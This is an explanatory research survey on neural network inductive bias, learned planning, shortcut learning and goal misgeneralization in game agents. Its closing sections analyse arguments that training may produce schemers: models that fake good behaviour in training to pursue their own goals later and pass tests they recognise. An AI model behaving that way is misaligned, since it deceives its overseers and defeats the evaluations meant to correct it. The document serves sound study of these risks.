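In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights of a similar network. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels. In 59 of them, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the values stored in those 59 lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%.

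The planning procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent mark the first squares of possible paths.
2. Other filters extend each path by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters spread back along the path until it disappears and another can replace it.
4. Where two paths compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

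The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it could sustain longer paths and solved a 40-by-40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its path-extending filters by 1.4. They found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers that act as agents exist, and the network they studied is the strongest case so far. It generates alternatives, rejects some of them and selects among the rest. The objective is the weakest part of the case. The values in the channels act somewhat like a score, but they don't include path length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because these connect to a target first. Under a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective, the network only partly qualifies.

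Bush and colleagues also tested whether planning depends on loops. They found evidence of plans in an agent with one layer that ran nine times per move and in another with nine layers that ran once, though both still had memory between moves. They also examined a network with 24 blocks and no recurrence. Its plans for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent up to about the sixteenth. In two of the four levels shown in detail, it had a successful plan by the tenth block. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that training can produce a separate copy of each planning step in a network without loops, which makes search less compact but still possible.

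### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn from examples in its input without changing its weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews research that explains some cases of it as gradient descent carried out inside the network. A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network must predict the output for 3. Start with the rule $y = wx$ and $w = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size 0.2, gives

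$$w = 0.2 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 2$$

so the prediction is 6. An attention layer without softmax can get the same answer directly. It multiplies each example's output by the product of that example's input and the new input, adds the results and scales the sum: $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$.

According to *Context Collapse*, Ahn and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simplified transformer trained to its optimum on regression problems performs exactly one step of gradient descent, adjusted to the typical inputs. Other studies from the same year found that trained transformers closely follow gradient descent and can learn more advanced methods. Gradient descent improves a candidate solution according to an objective, so this is a learned optimizer in a narrow sense. But the objective is only the error on a few examples, and one or a few steps of arithmetic don't amount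 to planning. The networks were also trained on regression problems, so the results don't show that models trained on ordinary text work this way.

The evidence from language models is thinner. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that could use some of GPT-2's layers to predict the model's likely tokens four positions ahead. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites evidence of planning in poems, which came from tracing a model's internal computations. A model needs information about later text to plan, but it could have that information without comparing alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026) still described a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in a small version of GPT-2 and explaining planning in the largest models.

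### Do these cases favour either account?

None of these experiments distinguishes between the two accounts. The researchers didn't measure the complexity of the functions the networks learned, vary the networks' preferred complexity, or compare how much of weight space is filled by solutions that use search and how much by other solutions.

The chess and regression networks also can't test lukemarks's argument, which is about training data that don't describe an optimizer. Leela's network learned to predict how often a tree search visited each move, so its data came from an optimizer. In the regression problems, the best answer is the solution to an optimization problem.

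Sokoban is a better test, because the agent received rewards but no examples of planning. But a good move in Sokoban is one that leads to a solution, and a planner computes which moves do. A successful planner's outputs therefore match the target under complexity matching. Under simplicity preference, the planner is a compact solution, particularly in a convolutional network that reuses its filters. The toy model based on varied environments also predicts planning, because every level is different.

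A more informative experiment would train networks on random mazes, independently varying weight reuse and the scaling factor $\alpha$ inside the activation function. Half the networks would reuse the same weights at every step, and half would have separate weights for each step, with equal computation per maze. If compactness favours search, networks that reuse weights should contain search procedures more often than equally accurate networks with separate weights. Complexity matching predicts that $\alpha$ will affect accuracy on new mazes, but it makes no prediction about which of two equally accurate networks searches.

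## What is learned when a simple wrong rule also fits the data?

Suppose nearly every photograph of a water bird in a training set shows water in the background. A network can label these photographs correctly by detecting water, but it will then mislabel a water bird standing on land. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It can predict new examples from the same source almost perfectly, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem, which appears only when conditions change.

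If networks always prefer the simplest function that fits the data, they should learn a wrong rule whenever it fits and is simpler than the intended one. Under complexity matching, which rule they learn should depend on the architecture.

### Changing the architecture changes the shortcut

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues placed a uniform band of colour beside each handwritten digit. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. It could fit the training data by reading the digit or by applying a simple linear rule to the colour. Two test sets, one with randomized colours and the other with randomized digits, showed which feature the network relied on.

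The researchers trained small networks with different activation functions and varied the scaling factor $\alpha$ inside them. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, networks with a small $\alpha$ had a low preferred complexity and relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digits peaked at an intermediate $\alpha$ and then fell, most steeply for sine, whose complexity also rises fastest. Complexity matching predicts such a peak, but the researchers didn't measure the complexity of the digit rule separately, so the experiment can't confirm that the peak lies where the two complexities are equal.

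The 2025 study by Teney and colleagues used a harder pair of features. Each image was a collage of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, and in training both halves indicated the correct class. ReLU networks used only the digit. When the digit was random and only the photograph indicated the class, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

The researchers then learned two activation functions, one for each half, and each shifted the network toward relying on its half. The shift toward photographs was incomplete, since accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits.

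Complexity matching does not easily explain this reversal, because the preference changed while the architecture stayed the same. The preference may have reversed because the search had tuned each curve for training runs of limited length. The search also used validation images in which only one half was informative, and a network normally lacks that information. The training images alone gave no reason to prefer the photographs.

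### How much data does it take to give up a shortcut?

A shortcut is often slightly unreliable even in the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will abandon it. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message that describes the training labels. The message contains a rule and then whatever corrections the rule needs. Apart from a constant, its expected length for $N$ examples is

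$$L + N D$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex rule with better predictions gives the shorter message once

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

Suppose colour predicts a yes/no label correctly 75% of the time and the shape of a digit always does. With the colour rule, encoding the labels takes 0.81 bits per label. If the shape rule takes 900 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 1,110 examples. If colour is right only 60% of the time, encoding takes 0.97 bits per label, and the shape rule gives the shorter total after about 930 examples.

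To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. As predicted, the networks used colour when data were scarce and shape when data were plentiful.

In another version, the digit's shape gave the correct label only 85% of the time. Colour could give it every time, but the colours meant different things in two sets of images, and only a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which set an image came from. To use this clue, a network had to memorize 100 random patterns. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With more data, they switched to using colour with the patterns, which would be useless on images from other sources. More data can therefore lead a network away from the rule its designers want if an unwanted rule predicts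 the training labels better.

Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

The result supports a narrower conclusion about simplicity than the correlation suggests. Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ by training the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, and adding up its excess errors before it had learned the feature. A "simple" rule here therefore means one that this network learns from few examples. The same rules might have different values of $L$ for a sine network, which might then switch at a different point. If so, the theory would also be compatible with complexity matching, but they tested only one architecture.

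If both rules predict every training label perfectly, as in the collages, the difference in $D$ is zero and the switch never happens. More data of the same kind can't help, so the training set has to include some examples on which the shortcut fails.

### From wrong features to wrong goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. A simple proxy for the intended objective can earn full reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games and then changed the levels so that the proxy and the objective came apart:

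| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Agent's behaviour in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Runs to the end and usually ignores the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | The goal is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Chooses the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
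| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes. Langosco and colleagues therefore distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent appears to pursue the wrong goal, from a loss of ability. Their formal test is whether the agent's path is more probable for something that pursues a goal than for something that doesn't, and whether the agent's reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define "low".

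That gap matters in CoinRun because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In the replication in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. The trained agent ran straight past the coin instead of seeking it out.

A little variety in training made a large difference in the coin task. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The maze task required more variety, because agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around the corner.

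The compression formula roughly shows why 2% can be enough. If a rule gets 2% of yes/no labels wrong, correcting its errors takes about 0.14 bits per label, or 14,000 bits over 100,000 examples. A considerably more complex rule that avoids those errors can therefore still give a shorter total description. This is only an analogy, since a reward isn't a label.

An agent can still earn a high average reward despite rare failures. If the proxy fails in 1% of levels, an agent that follows it loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may not correct this. Training can instead minimize the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level, so that a failure counts fully however rare the level is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately achieving this objective rules out goal misgeneralization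 in its setting, whereas approximately maximizing average reward doesn't. In grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust than training on random levels, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

### Did the agents choose the simplest goal?

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that use simpler features, better suit the network's inductive bias, or bring more frequent feedback. The agent that hoarded keys may have done so because keys are easier to get than opened chests, so simplicity isn't the only possible explanation.

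One agent can also learn two different proxies. In the CoinRun agent, the critic (the part that estimates future reward) gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values just before the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor (the part that chooses actions) went through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. The researchers concluded that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. If training selected the simplest goal that fits the data, the two would be more likely to learn the same goal.

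The preference for yellow gems turned out to be partly arbitrary. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the screen image (red, green or blue), and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed could change an agent's preferences. So a preference for simplicity may explain why agents use colour, but not which colour they follow.

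None of these experiments varied an architecture's preferred complexity or measured the complexity of the competing goals. The claims that simplicity preference favours a proxy and that a different architecture might learn the intended objective instead are inferences from the image experiments. Langosco and colleagues also stress that their agents don't demonstrate learned optimizers, because goal misgeneralization can occur without internal search.

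### The argument that simplicity favours deception

The agents in these games had no idea that they were in training. A more capable model might know, and this changes the problem. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the paper on learned optimizers, used the term deceptive alignment for a model that behaves well so that training will preserve it and it can pursue its own goal later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, analysed the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and called such models schemers. It runs roughly as follows:

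1. A sufficiently capable model understands what its designers want and how training works.
2. If it has a long-term goal of its own, behaving well in training helps it to achieve that goal.
3. This holds for almost any long-term goal, whereas an aligned model needs the particular goal its designers intended.
4. If training favours simple models, it can choose the simplest of the many goals that lead to scheming, which is probably simpler than the intended one.

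During training, the schemer and the aligned model behave identically, so only inductive bias can decide between them. According to Hubinger, if training has low path dependence, it ends at the simplest model that fits, whatever happens along the way, much as in the ladder account. If path dependence is high, the result depends on what the model learns first. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence and cited grokking as evidence. Hubinger also said in the talk that networks trained on coloured shapes always learn colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found differences between random seeds, which suggests that such choices can be less predictable, at least in reinforcement learning.

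According to the summary *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones but slower, because they do more reasoning. A strong enough preference for fast programs could therefore offset the advantage of being simpler. The summary also argues that designers probably wouldn't impose such a preference, since it would make models less capable.

### How large is the advantage?

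Hubinger's simplified analysis splits a model's complexity into its knowledge of the world, its procedure for reaching goals, and the goal itself. Only the goal differs between the schemer and the aligned model. Carlsmith estimated how much complexity a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

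This estimate is still too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to imitate an honest model. The saving can come only from a shorter pointer from the goal to a concept the model already has. With $2^{50}$ concepts (about a million billion), a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

Whether a difference of 50 parameters matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith found it most plausible that a simpler algorithm raises reward by freeing parameters for other uses, in which case 50 parameters are negligible. But if training resembles a random draw from the weights that fit the data, as in the sampling arguments, the absolute difference matters whatever the size of the model, and 50 bits could change the odds by a factor of up to $2^{50}$.

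The same reasoning applies to every other difference between the two models. A schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to stop, and Carlsmith notes that this could take extra parameters. If it takes more than 50 bits, the aligned model has the advantage instead. Nobody has measured either quantity, so it is uncertain which model has the advantage.

Carlsmith also questioned what "simple" means here. It could mean the length of the model's algorithm when written in a language such as Python, or the number of parameters the network uses. If it only means "more probable before training", the argument assumes its conclusion. Another question is why the preference should extend to goals. Simple theories often predict well because many patterns in the world are simple, but there is no true goal for a simple goal to approximate.

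The argument also implies, oddly, that a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximize hydrogen if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith was sceptical of this, and the goals in the game experiments were all obviously connected to training. Overall, Carlsmith thought that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference in simplicity may be very small.

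### Do counting arguments prove too much?

In a closely related argument that doesn't rely on simplicity, training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to alignment. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody in which networks should always overfit because many more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit and generalize.

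Belrose and Pope gave the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data has more than 400 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, yet the network generalized. Belrose and Pope concluded that treating all the possibilities as equally likely is a mistake, and they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

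The parody works against an argument that counts functions, but not against one that counts weight settings. Simple functions correspond to far more settings, so counting settings predicts that networks generalize. Steven Byrnes made a similar point in a comment on the post, calling the counting argument and the simplicity argument two sides of the same coin. A specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names a particular goal, and chance will rarely pick the intended goal.

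Another commenter objected that CoinRun doesn't fit this pessimism. Countless strange rules agree with "get the coin" on all the training levels, even when 2% of the coins are in random places, but the agents learned to get the coin. Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents can't scheme. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so extra training levels aren't evidence against it. In the terms of Marty and colleagues, it has the same $D$ as the aligned model, and only $L$ can distinguish them. Byrnes agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

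So the reply defends the form of the argument but doesn't establish its conclusion. That would require comparing how many weight settings produce schemers with how many produce aligned models, and nobody knows how to do this. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is undefined until a sampling method is specified. It is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if a point along a radius is, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is. The post still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

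### What matching changes

Belrose and Pope also argued that inductive bias counts against scheming. They said networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue that it is no longer being tested. In a later comment, Belrose expected networks' simplicity preference to be unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. A schemer could therefore be simple when measured by the length of its goal's description, but complex when measured by how abruptly its behaviour changes.

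Under complexity matching, this second consideration depends on the architecture. A ReLU network should be less likely to learn abrupt switches than a sine network with a large $\alpha$. This is an inference, and the effect may be small for two reasons. A single switch adds little to the average complexity of a function, just as a list of 32 zeros followed by 32 ones has a low total variation. And a cue that looks subtle to a reader can make a large difference inside a language model, which already has to respond to single words such as "not".

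Complexity matching also weakens the premise that training always prefers the simplest model, but it gives no reason to expect an aligned model instead. As with learned optimizers, the experiments measured only the complexity of outputs, and the simplest model and the aligned model produce the same outputs on the training data.

To find a suitable activation function for the collages, researchers needed validation images on which the two features disagreed. Designers who wanted to tune an architecture against scheming would similarly need situations in which a schemer and an aligned model behave differently. But a schemer that recognized those situations as tests would behave well in them too.
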